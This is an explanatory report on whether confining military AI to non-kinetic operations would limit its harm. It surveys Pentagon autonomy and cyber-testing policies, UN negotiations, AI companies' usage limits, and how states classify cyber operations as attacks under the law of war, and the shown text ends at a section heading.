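# Does confining military AI to non-kinetic operations bound its harm?

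## What would it mean to confine military AI to non-kinetic operations?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, including steering drones, sorting satellite images, planning supply runs, breaking into computer networks and suggesting what to strike. One proposed safeguard would keep AI out of kinetic operations, which harm by physical force that a weapon delivers, such as a bomb, a missile or a bullet. Armed forces would use AI only in non-kinetic operations, which rely on other means, such as computer code, radio jamming, information or analysis. Supporters hope that an AI that cannot fire anything cannot do very much harm, even when it errs or someone misuses it.

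The idea usually appears in narrower forms aimed at autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2026 bill on military AI would limit AI in nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapon systems but leave non-lethal systems alone, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. However, the bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists cyber operations among the "high-consequence" uses that senior officials would have to approve. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Defense cut off the AI company Anthropic, which had demanded that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous targeting or for spying on Americans. Much of the worry in both cases is about a machine that picks a target and fires, and confining AI to non-kinetic work turns that worry into a general rule.

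### Why the limit appeals

The rule is appealing partly because it is easy to state and, at least for hardware, easy to check. An inspector can see whether a vehicle carries a missile.

It also fits what people fear. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In every country, the non-lethal uses scored higher on average, and a system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest. The survey supports the proposal, but it classed finding enemy supply routes in satellite images as non-lethal, and armies often look for supply routes in order to bomb them. People may accept this use because they don't see the deaths it leads to.

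The limit could also mean keeping AI at least one step away from killing. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that lethality depends mostly on use, since a household hammer can kill and high explosive need not if a soldier aims it only at objects. They identify only three kinds of autonomous weapon for which lethality might be ruled out entirely: those that work purely in the electromagnetic spectrum, in cyberspace or in information warfare. This is strong support for the limit, but they add that cyber attacks can harm people through their effects, and that jamming creates "equally real risks" through failed navigation or misidentified aircraft. The term "non-kinetic" can understate this danger, since a pilot who loses navigation signals over mountains at night could crash and die.

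### Where the words come from

"Kinetic" comes from a Greek word for motion and was a scientific term before it was a military one. The military sense came from descriptions of ammunition. *kinetic* (2026), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins.org, finds "kinetic energy projectile" in use by 1976 for a solid shot, as distinct from shaped explosive charges and lasers. By 1997 an American general, Jack Sheehan, was using the word for shooting in general, saying that the object in a future crisis would be "to avoid going kinetic". *"Kinetic" Connections* (Whitman, 2011) recounts that the journalist Timothy Noah introduced "kinetic warfare" to his readers in 2002 as a retronym, a label like "acoustic guitar" that is needed only once another kind exists. The American Dialect Society chose "kinetic event" as the most euphemistic word of 2010.

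Some operations described as "non-kinetic" were fairly gentle. The earliest use of the term in *kinetic* dates from 2007 and describes a medical project for Afghan villages. The Christian Science Monitor's *Other ways than by (kinetic) warfare* contrasted kinetic operations with psychological warfare, but also with building schools and opening clinics. Around the same time, U.S. Air Force doctrine was already using "non-kinetic" for attacks on computer networks. Sharing a term with clinics may have made these attacks seem less harmful.

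The armed forces did not settle on a definition either. Berwanger (2019) explained in *Fire for Effect* that officers used "kinetic" constantly, but the word appeared nowhere in U.S. joint doctrine, the guidance common to all the services, because the services and commands could not agree on what it meant. The U.S. Air Force does describe kinetic and non-kinetic actions in its own doctrine, and it treats lethal and nonlethal effects separately. The two distinctions are separate because non-kinetic actions can have lethal effects, as ALSSA, a U.S. military centre that writes guidance for several services, points out. ALSSA counts electronic attack, space control, cyber operations and information operations as non-kinetic.

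### What falls on each side

Bombs, missiles, guns and the drones that carry them are kinetic by any definition. Non-kinetic operations include cyber operations (using code or network access to spy on, disrupt or damage computers and what they control), electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio and radar) and information operations (shaping what people believe). In the broad version of the proposal, they also include intelligence, planning, logistics and recommending targets.

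That last group is the problem, because so much military AI belongs to it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts the roles of military AI into four main categories, only one of which consists of weapons. The others are decision support, which includes processing intelligence and nominating targets; support for operations, such as logistics; and the army's office work.

Scholars sort these roles differently. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, in *charting new waters*, puts intelligence and logistics in a separate class, "sustainment and support", and offensive cyber operations under "adversarial and non-kinetic". Her "adversarial and kinetic" class includes both autonomous weapons and AI for tactical decisions. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) adopts her scheme and counts AI that helps to identify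 targets as kinetic, even though the software only marks them on a screen. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes autonomy as kinetic but automation as non-kinetic, and lists precision-guided munitions among the military results of automation. A rule confining military AI to non-kinetic operations would therefore have to define which uses count as non-kinetic.

### Three ways to draw the line

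The disagreements come from three different criteria: the means an operation uses, the effect it produces, and the role the AI plays in it.

Teo (2008), in *The Acme of Skill*, found that the U.S. Air Force mixed two criteria. Its doctrine defined kinetic actions by their means ("bombs, bullets, rockets, and other munitions") and non-kinetic actions largely by their effects, which it called mainly indirect. A warning shot into the air satisfies both definitions. Teo proposed using effect alone, so that an action is kinetic if it directly injures, kills or destroys the enemy it is meant for. This is consistent, but Teo accepts that it makes a North Korean nuclear test non-kinetic, since the test's purpose is to impress and deter. The words "directly" and "meant for" also exclude bystanders who suffer later.

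A wider effects test could count more than physical harm. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponization that also includes "digital harm", such as disabling critical infrastructure, on the ground that an AI system "need not pull a trigger" to create strategic risk.

The role criterion separates an AI that acts from an AI that advises a human who then acts. Several critics of military AI want controls on advisory systems too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes enhanced oversight for AI that only advises on the use of lethal force, because such a system may shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for meaningful human control over every system in military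 operations, whether or not it is a weapon.

If "non-kinetic" means "causes no physical harm", then confining AI to non-kinetic operations prevents physical harm by definition. But the rule is then just an instruction to cause no physical harm, and it gives a commander no way to know beforehand which operations to refuse. The proposal has real content only if it defines non-kinetic operations by their means, such as code, jamming, information or analysis, whatever their effects turn out to be. Whether the harm stays small is then an empirical question.

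### A hospital on the grid

Suppose an AI opens the breakers of a power grid that feeds a hospital. Breakers are large switches that connect or cut off power lines, and on a modern grid, industrial control systems can operate them remotely. These systems are computers that run physical equipment, including pumps, turbines and furnaces. Sensors report pressure, temperature or voltage, and a controller compares each reading with its target and sends a command to a valve, motor or switch. Human operators watch on screens and can send commands too. An intruder who gains control of these computers may be able to send the same commands.

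So the breakers open and the hospital goes dark. Its backup generator fails to start, and a patient on a ventilator dies.

The operation was non-kinetic if the term is defined by means, because the AI used only code. If the term is defined by effect, the answer depends on which effects count. The operation was still non-kinetic under Teo's test, because its target was the grid and nothing on the grid broke. If the patient's death also counts, the operation had the same effect as a lethal kinetic attack. A rule that limits AI to an advisory role would have barred the operation, because the AI acted. But that rule would have allowed the AI to recommend that an officer open the breakers, and the patient would still have died if the officer had done so.

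Some variants show how far the three criteria come apart:

| What the AI does | Line by means | Line by effect | Line by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the breakers itself | Allowed | Allowed if only direct damage counts; barred if the death counts | Barred |
| Advises an officer to open them | Allowed | Allowed if only direct damage counts; barred if the death counts | Allowed |
| Advises an officer to bomb the substation | Allowed if the AI's own means count; barred if the bomb counts | Barred | Allowed |
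| Guides a missile into the substation | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The missile is the only example with the same answer in every column. Advice to bomb shows that even drawing the line by means requires deciding whether to classify the AI's own work or the whole operation it serves. The broad version of the proposal is based on the AI's own work, so target recommendation counts as non-kinetic.

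### What the law already asks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, limits harm to civilians through three rules. Distinction requires a force to direct its operations only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires a force to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the method that spares civilians most, and warn civilians where circumstances allow.

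A planner who wants to switch off the grid would therefore have to ask whether it serves the enemy's forces, what the blackout would do to the hospital, and whether cutting a single line would be enough. These questions apply whether or not the weapon is a bomb. Inside Defense quotes a draft U.S. doctrine that holds cyber operations to the same legal standards as "kinetic attack operations", but lawyers disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an "attack", the category that carries the fullest legal duties.

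The law does not set a fixed limit on harm, however. Proportionality weighs incidental harm against military advantage, so a large enough advantage can make a great deal of incidental harm lawful. Beyond this general law, few rules govern non-kinetic technologies. Dumbacher observes that binding treaties cover some kinetic technologies, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, while non-kinetic ones have had informal cooperation at best.

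### What it would take to bound the harm

Bounding harm means limiting how bad the worst case can be. A rule that makes the typical operation milder but doesn't limit the worst case reduces harm without bounding it. For confinement to bound harm, the worst non-kinetic outcome would have to be clearly milder, in four respects, than the worst that AI could do with weapons, though it could still be harmful.

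Severity is how bad the harm can get for the people it reaches. It ranges from lost files or an evening without power to the death of a patient whose ventilator shuts off.

Scale is how many people or systems one operation can reach. Brookings (2024) provides a threshold for the upper end in a glossary for unofficial U.S.–Chinese talks on military AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's population or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even temporarily. The definition is not limited to events caused by weapons, so a blackout that disabled half of a nation's infrastructure would qualify.

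Harm is irreversible if no one can undo it. Non-kinetic means look promising here, since an engineer can close an undamaged breaker again, but even a short outage can cause the patient's death, which is permanent. Brookings similarly notes that designers intend non-lethal weapons to have reversible effects, but some of these weapons can cause lasting injury or death by accident or through incorrect use.

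Surprise is how far the result can differ from what the people in charge expected. The officer who approved the operation may not have known that the hospital was on that line, or that its generator was broken. Some cyber attacks are also hard to control once they have begun, as Lundgren and Wood note. A limit on surprise matters for the other three as well, because a commander can keep an operation below a given severity or scale only if someone can predict, before it starts, roughly how it will end.

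## Where do current rules on military AI draw the line, and where do they put cyber operations?

The main U.S. rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It aims largely to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the same basic approach.

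The directive does not separate kinetic from non-kinetic AI, though it would be a likely place for such a rule. Both editions apply to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but exclude cyber operations. The 2012 edition exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 edition shortens this to "cyberspace capabilities". So the directive covers a robot that jams radios but not an AI that opens a power grid's breakers, although both are non-kinetic.

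### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" on its own. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never specified what level is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that U.S. diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

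A weapon must also complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. For most fully autonomous weapons, three of the department's top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. Among other things, these reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target.

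The directive bans nothing, though even senior officers have misread it. In 2022 the Washington think tank CSIS published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which corrected a colonel and a four-star general who both believed that Pentagon policy required a human to approve each lethal engagement. The policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". As recently as June 2026, a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 edition contains no such requirement.

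The senior review may still push designers towards human control. CSIS noted that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through it in almost ten years, and took this as proof of how demanding it was. Keeping an operator to choose the targets is often easier, since semi-autonomous weapons skip the review. Just Security describes drones from the company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but whose operators reportedly make the final decision to strike. Commanders may have wanted that anyway. The directive doesn't put the same pressure on builders of autonomous cyber tools, because it doesn't cover those tools.

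One exemption from the senior review covers autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", which means equipment and supplies but not people. The 2012 edition gives "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. This is the closest the directive comes to the proposed limit, but it is much narrower. The force must also be non-lethal and aimed at things, so the drafters evidently did not think that being non-kinetic was enough to make a weapon low-risk. The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a jammer meant only to silence a radio could qualify even if a pilot later crashed because of it.

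The treatment of an electrical substation shows how the parts fit together:

| What happens to the substation | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Does the system need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone selects it and bombs it | Yes | Yes |
| A drone bombs it after an operator selects it | Yes | No |
| An autonomous jammer cuts its radio links | Yes | No, if the force is non-lethal |
| Software recommends it to an officer, who orders a strike | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | No |
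| An AI opens its breakers through the network | No | No |

### Why the Pentagon left cyber out

Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive*, which covered the original directive, linked the exemption to the Pentagon's desire for computer systems that could respond to threats in real time and its shortage of specialists to run cyber operations by hand. These were the reporter's explanations, and the article quoted no official.

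Plan X was a Pentagon programme to build a command system for planning and launching cyber operations. Its organisers asked contractors how planners could mark actions for a machine to carry out "without operator monitoring", and how a mission could continue if communications failed. The 2012 directive was stricter about unmanned aircraft and vehicles with semi-autonomous weapons. If one lost contact, it was not to engage any target that an operator had not already selected. A Plan X program might also have carried out only the steps a planner had approved, but the directive did not require this limit.

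When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who then directed its emerging capabilities policy office, explained to reporters why the directive did not cover cyber systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* reports that he believed the original directive had already excluded them, and that he said "a number of different policies" governed their development and use. He said the department did not think it necessary to add a cyber requirement "at this time".

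That is a good reason if the other policies require as much as the directive does. Outsiders had trouble checking this because the instruction on testing cyber weapons then in force carried the prefix "O-", which the department uses for documents meant for official use only. Secrecy may also have been a reason for the exclusion, although Horowitz did not mention it. Many cyber weapons depend on a flaw that the target has not noticed, and become useless once the target repairs it. But secrecy is a weak reason to skip the senior review, because the review takes place inside the department, which also has to review other secret weapons.

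Speed is a better reason, but it doesn't justify such a broad exclusion. CSIS groups cyber weapons with missile defences as autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already use and broadly accept. When missiles are coming in fast, operators don't have time to approve each shot. The directive therefore exempts certain defensive systems from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at materiel, such as the incoming missiles. These systems still have to meet its rules on testing and human judgment. The Pentagon could have treated cyber defence the same way. Speed is a weaker reason to exclude offensive cyber operations, because planners can often choose when to start them, but the directive excludes them just as completely.

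In its report on the 2012 edition, Nextgov objected that with less human control, a computer glitch could let mistakes go unchecked. The directive's own definitions suggest how much the cyber exclusion leaves out. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but every tank of one model is too general a group. If the directive covered code, a program that spreads by itself and disables every industrial controller of one model would presumably count as a fully autonomous weapon. Senior officials would then have to approve it twice, whereas the actual directive doesn't require their approval at all.

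The 2023 edition does treat cyber attacks as a danger to American weapons. It lists enemy hacking among the causes of weapon failure and requires repeated cyber testing of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

### The July 2026 rule on testing cyber weapons

The Pentagon has since published one of the other policies, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which took effect on 15 July 2026 and replaced the restricted instruction from 2022. It covers cyber weapons, the platforms that launch them, and tools for getting into a network. It also explicitly covers AI, by including "any compiled or scripted code employing decision logic to cause an attack effect".

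Before testers finish their test plan for a new cyber weapon, they must formally assess its hazards. They must identify how the weapon might interact with critical infrastructure and with "high-consequence systems", including nuclear weapons, the systems that control them, and their power supplies. The testers use the results to set limits on the test. They then work through a list of more than 20 considerations, such as reliability, safety and misuse. One is collateral damage, which the instruction defines as "potential unintended harm or disruption" to systems, people or organisations other than the target, often including civilian infrastructure. Another is "co-optability", or how easily someone else could take over the weapon and reuse it. Evaluators must be able to work independently and must record the conditions under which the weapon would fail.

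This is a serious attempt to reduce unexpected effects. A planner who wanted to black out a military base could learn from a collateral damage assessment that the same power line supplied a hospital. The assessment might still miss that the hospital's backup generator was broken. The instruction itself sets no level of collateral damage that would disqualify a weapon, and more detailed standards are in a separate guidebook that only authorised people can read.

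The instruction has broad exceptions. It leaves existing approvals in place, so the forces can keep using cyber weapons they approved earlier. It does not cover unmodified, publicly available software, or operations under the separate laws for intelligence activities unless someone specifically authorises their inclusion. It also excludes techniques that use "a target's native functionality", meaning functions already built into the target. On a power grid, for example, opening the breakers may take only the operators' everyday commands. The Pentagon would have to test a purpose-built tool for breaking in, but the instruction would not cover the technique of sending those commands.

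In an emergency, the head of a combatant command, such as the one for the Middle East, may also skip some of the tests by waiving one or more considerations, though never all of them. The head of U.S. Cyber Command decides on waivers for operations under that command's authority. A commander may request a waiver with no time limit. Testers must complete the skipped tests later and report any unintended consequences, which mainly helps later operations. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, not the commander who wants the weapon.

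The larger difference is that the cyber instruction covers testing but not human control. It addresses whether a weapon works as designed and what else it might damage. It has no equivalent of the directive's rule on human judgment, no review by three top officials, and no general requirement that an operation stop or ask for help once it leaves its intended time and area. An AI could pass every test and still choose its own targets, though other policies, some of them secret, may restrict this.

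### The rewrite that the White House ordered

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The stated aim is the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the cyber exclusion. The deadline passed in early September, and no new edition seems to have become public by early December.

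Just Security argues that the update should clarify the directive's definitions. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, or whether that would go beyond the group the commander selected. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are even harder to classify. The company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which agents would help plan and execute operations. This doesn't clearly fit any of the directive's categories, because the directive focuses on weapons and an agent could do its most important work before anyone aims a weapon.

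Congress may also act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would bar the military from letting AI decide on nuclear use, using it to track constitutionally protected groups, or using it to plan attacks unless humans exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define those levels. The clause on planning attacks could matter a great deal for cyber operations, because it might apply to software that has no connection to a weapon. That would depend on whether shutting down a power grid with code counts as an "attack".

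### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. As of March 2026, there was still no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the U.S. Congressional Research Service (2026).

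The December 2025 version of the negotiators' draft, known as the "rolling text", comes close to a definition. It describes an autonomous weapon system as one or more "weapons" together with technology that can identify, select and engage a target. The draft does not mention cyber operations, and its proposed limits on how autonomous weapon systems may operate would apply only to systems that fit this description.

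The treaty's remit helps explain the silence on cyber operations. Its members meet to regulate conventional weapons, and many of them would probably resist extending that mandate to computer code. The treaty does cover conventional weapons that are not kinetic. Since 1995, one of its protocols has banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

It is hard to tell whether the rolling text covers code. Malware that searches a network for a certain controller and disables it does identify, select and engage a target in the ordinary sense of those words, so the answer depends on whether it counts as a "weapon". The Pentagon's testing instruction uses the term "cyber weapons", while Directive 3000.09 uses "cyberspace capabilities". A government could treat code as a weapon on its own test range and still deny in Geneva that the rolling text applies to it.

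The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026 but did not get one. In November 2026, the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons extended the talks by two years without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A Just Security article from a few months earlier attributed the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. Adding cyber operations would make a definition even harder to agree on, and a single country can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule. Diplomats who want a treaty on armed drones therefore have a practical reason to leave cyber operations out, even if they worry about them.

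### What AI companies have refused

Companies that supply AI could in principle set a stricter limit. In January 2026, Liang recounts, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their systems. In February, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, refused to allow its model to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon dropped the company as a supplier in March.

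Anthropic's two refusals turned on how much control humans kept over a weapon and whom the government watched, not on whether an operation was kinetic. It objected to surveillance, which is non-kinetic, and its ban on fully autonomous weapons did not keep Claude out of bombing campaigns. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the U.S. campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. Cyber operations were not one of the two uses Anthropic refused.

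On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with AI companies for "lawful operational use". Wording like this leaves the limits to the law, because a company that accepts it does not prohibit any lawful operations. It covers both cyber operations and air strikes, as long as they are lawful.

The White House's June memorandum made it harder for companies to enforce their own limits. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The government's concern is understandable, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle. But if a company sold the Pentagon a model only for non-kinetic work and trained it to refuse to guide missiles,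 officials might well see that refusal as the kind of block the memorandum forbids.

### Has anyone adopted the limit itself?

None of these rules confines AI to non-kinetic operations. Even the Pentagon's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment only removes a review requirement for some weapons.

If the Pentagon confined military AI to non-kinetic operations under the current rules, AI use would shift from kinetic weapons, the most autonomous of which need approval from top officials, towards cyber operations, for which the published rules require testing but no particular degree of human control. Any gain in safety would then depend heavily on cyber operations being less dangerous in themselves, or on the law of war restraining them where Pentagon policy does not.

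## When does the law of war treat a cyber operation as an attack?

Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber operations, so limits on them depend heavily on the law of war. Its strictest rules, those on distinction, proportionality and precaution, apply in full only to "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Forces have fewer and vaguer duties in operations that fall short of an attack. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but its core rules on attacks also bind them as customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as legally required.

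"Attack" has a much narrower meaning in the law of war than in everyday use, and whether an operation counts as one determines which rules apply. Journalists call the theft of files or the defacement of a website a "cyber attack". Military usage is also broad. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, cite a U.S. Army publication's instruction to soldiers to "attack threat data, information, and networks", which includes disrupting and manipulating them as well as destroying them. The law professor Schmitt (2012) considered "computer network attack" an adequate description outside the law.

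### Judging violence by its consequences

Article 49 does not define violence. A bomb is violent in its means, because it releases force, and in its effects, because it kills and destroys. Poison gas strikes nothing, but lawyers agree that releasing it on enemy troops is an attack because it harms the people who breathe it. If violent effects are enough for gas, it is hard to see why they would not be enough for code.

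Most governments that have addressed the point accept this reasoning. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that an operation with violent effects can qualify as an attack even if its means are not violent. Sweden would judge an act by "its effects rather than the means used". A 2010 Harvard commentary on air and missile warfare said the definition "also covers 'non-kinetic' attacks" that kill, injure, damage or destroy, though its writers admitted the issue was controversial. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its manual on the law of war, cites that commentary and holds that the rules on attacks do not depend on the type of weapon. A military AI confined to non-kinetic operations could therefore still carry out what the law treats as an attack.

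The harm need not be immediate either. CCDCOE reports that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have said that foreseeable indirect harm counts, and gives the example of intensive-care patients who die after an operation cuts off their hospital's power. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, adds people who die because a power grid fails in a winter storm, and people who starve after an operation against a food supply chain.

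Even Israel, which has one of the narrowest definitions of an attack, counts physical damage that a cyber operation is expected to cause indirectly. In 2020 Roy Schöndorf, a senior Israeli government lawyer, gave the example of an operation that shuts off the electricity at a military airfield. Although the code itself breaks nothing, the operation may be an attack if planners expect the outage to make a military aircraft crash, because the loss of power is then "a link in a chain of the expected physical damage".

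If no aircraft were involved and the outage only kept the base dark for a night, Israel would no longer call the operation an attack. France would call it one if the enemy had to repair or reinstall something to restore power.

### When a system just stops working

Israel and France disagree about whether a cyber operation counts as an attack if it causes only a loss of functionality, where a system stops doing its job although nothing in it is physically broken. Such loss is more common than physical harm. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) note that few recorded cyber operations have caused physical harm, while disrupted services and economic losses are far more frequent.

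The Tallinn Manual is the best-known attempt to settle the question. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of the cyber defence centre in Estonia and expanded it in 2017. Neither NATO nor any government has endorsed it, but it has strongly influenced governments' positions. Under its Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

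The experts then had to decide whether a computer that no longer works is "damaged". Bobenrieth and Watts report that a minority said it is not. The majority thought it could be, but disagreed about how serious the loss had to be and what kind of repair it had to require. One possible test is whether the repair requires replacing a physical part. Schmitt, who edited the manual, recalls that the experts agreed only that a permanent loss of functionality is damage.

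The experts also split over whether data is an "object". Most concluded that it is not, because it is intangible, so erasing it does not destroy an object. But the experts agreed that an operation on data is an attack if it will foreseeably cause physical destruction, as when someone alters a pump's settings so that the pump burns out.

### Where governments stand

By the end of 2025, 36 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 of them mention "attack". Six of these states treat an operation as an attack only if it causes physical harm, 12 say that disabling the target can be enough, and six leave the question open. Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an object. Seven say it is, two say it is not, and two are undecided.

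Israel states the restrictive view most clearly. It treats a cyber operation as an attack only if the operation is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, and holds that the "mere loss or impairment of functionality" of infrastructure is not enough. Denmark's test is whether the effects are similar to those of a kinetic attack, including foreseeable secondary effects such as deaths that follow when an operation disables a military air traffic control system. Both countries deny that data is an object, but accept that an operation on data can be an attack if it leads to physical harm.

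New Zealand is harder to classify because its definition includes "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic think this means permanent and irreversible loss, and they count New Zealand as restrictive. CCDCOE, however, lists it among the states for which disabling a target can be enough to count as an attack. Australia, another of the restrictive six, has a test that Bobenrieth and Watts find ambiguous, which is only whether an operation reaches the same threshold as a kinetic attack. As few as four states may therefore be firmly restrictive.

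France, Germany and Costa Rica define attacks broadly. France calls an operation an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, as long as the enemy must act to restore it. France does not count flooding a propaganda website with traffic so that nobody can reach it, because it compares this to jamming a broadcast. Germany counts harmful effects on communication and information systems, or on the information in them, but not breaking in and copying data. Costa Rica specifically includes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, even though the victim may be able to recover them.

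The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, also holds the expansive view. It considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network to be an attack, whether the means are kinetic or cyber. It regards the status of data as unresolved but argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, unprotected would create an important gap. France, Germany and Costa Rica treat data as an object.

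The 12-to-6 majority is weaker than it looks because most states have published no view, and the count gives Costa Rica, which has no army, the same weight as a major cyber power. Russia and China accept that international law applies but have not explained how it would work in cyber warfare, as Jeff Biller of the U.S. Air Force Academy observes in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). He found that states did not converge in 2025 on whether loss of functionality amounts to an attack.

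The United States has not clearly adopted either reading. The Department of Defense treats effects that are only reversible or temporary as signs that an operation is not an attack. Its examples are defacing a government web page, briefly interrupting internet service or communications, and spreading propaganda, which are too mild to offer much help with a power cut that lasts a week. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that states should consider, among other things, whether an operation has "kinetic or non-kinetic effects". In U.S. legal thinking, then, "non-kinetic" is one factor among several, and it describes the effects of an operation, not its means.

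The Pentagon has been slow to fill the gap. The cyber chapter takes up 15 of its manual's more than 1,200 pages, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the July 2023 update did not change even the chapter's citations. This could matter more as cyber operations spread through the forces. According to public sources, the president approves offensive cyber operations and can delegate that authority to the defence secretary, but Bobenrieth and Watts expect such decisions to fall to lower commanders and their lawyers in a fast-moving war. They describe a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only legal adviser to a large operations centre for three weeks.

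### Two data centres

Biggio and Kastelic use two hypothetical scenarios to show what difference the choice of reading makes. An armed force plans to plant a wiper, a program that erases data, in a power grid's industrial control system. The grid supplies two data centres, one that runs combat simulations for the enemy's armed forces and another that runs civilian applications and stores social security records.

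Suppose the planners expect the wiper to cause a catastrophic failure in the data centres' own power equipment and start fires. Everyone agrees that this is an attack, so the planners have to work through all three rules:

1. Under distinction, the military centre's building and servers are lawful targets if they contribute effectively to military action and if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. If data is an object, the planners must also sort the data, because the simulation software may be a lawful target but the social security records are not.
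2. Under proportionality, fire damage to the civilian centre and its servers counts as civilian harm. The lost records count only if data is an object.
3. Under precaution, they must call off the attack if they expect excessive harm. The lost records again count only if data is an object.

If the planners instead expect the same wiper to erase data without starting a fire, little changes for a state with expansive views on both attacks and data. Its planners may still aim only at the military data, and a wiper that also spreads uncontrollably through civilian data would be unlawful. They must also weigh the loss of the records. If erasing the military data would give the same advantage as destroying the building, they may even have to choose erasure because it endangers fewer civilians.

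A state with a restrictive view of what counts as an attack would not include erasing social security records, because the operation is not expected to cause injury or physical damage and, on this view, erasing data does not destroy an object. Its planners would not have to weigh the loss of the records against the military advantage, however many people depend on them.

| Duty | Fires expected | Only data lost, expansive reading | Only data lost, restrictive reading |
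|---|---|---|---|
| Aim only at military objectives | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count lost civilian data as harm | Only if data is an object | Yes | No |
| Take the precautions for attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What still binds an operation that is not an attack

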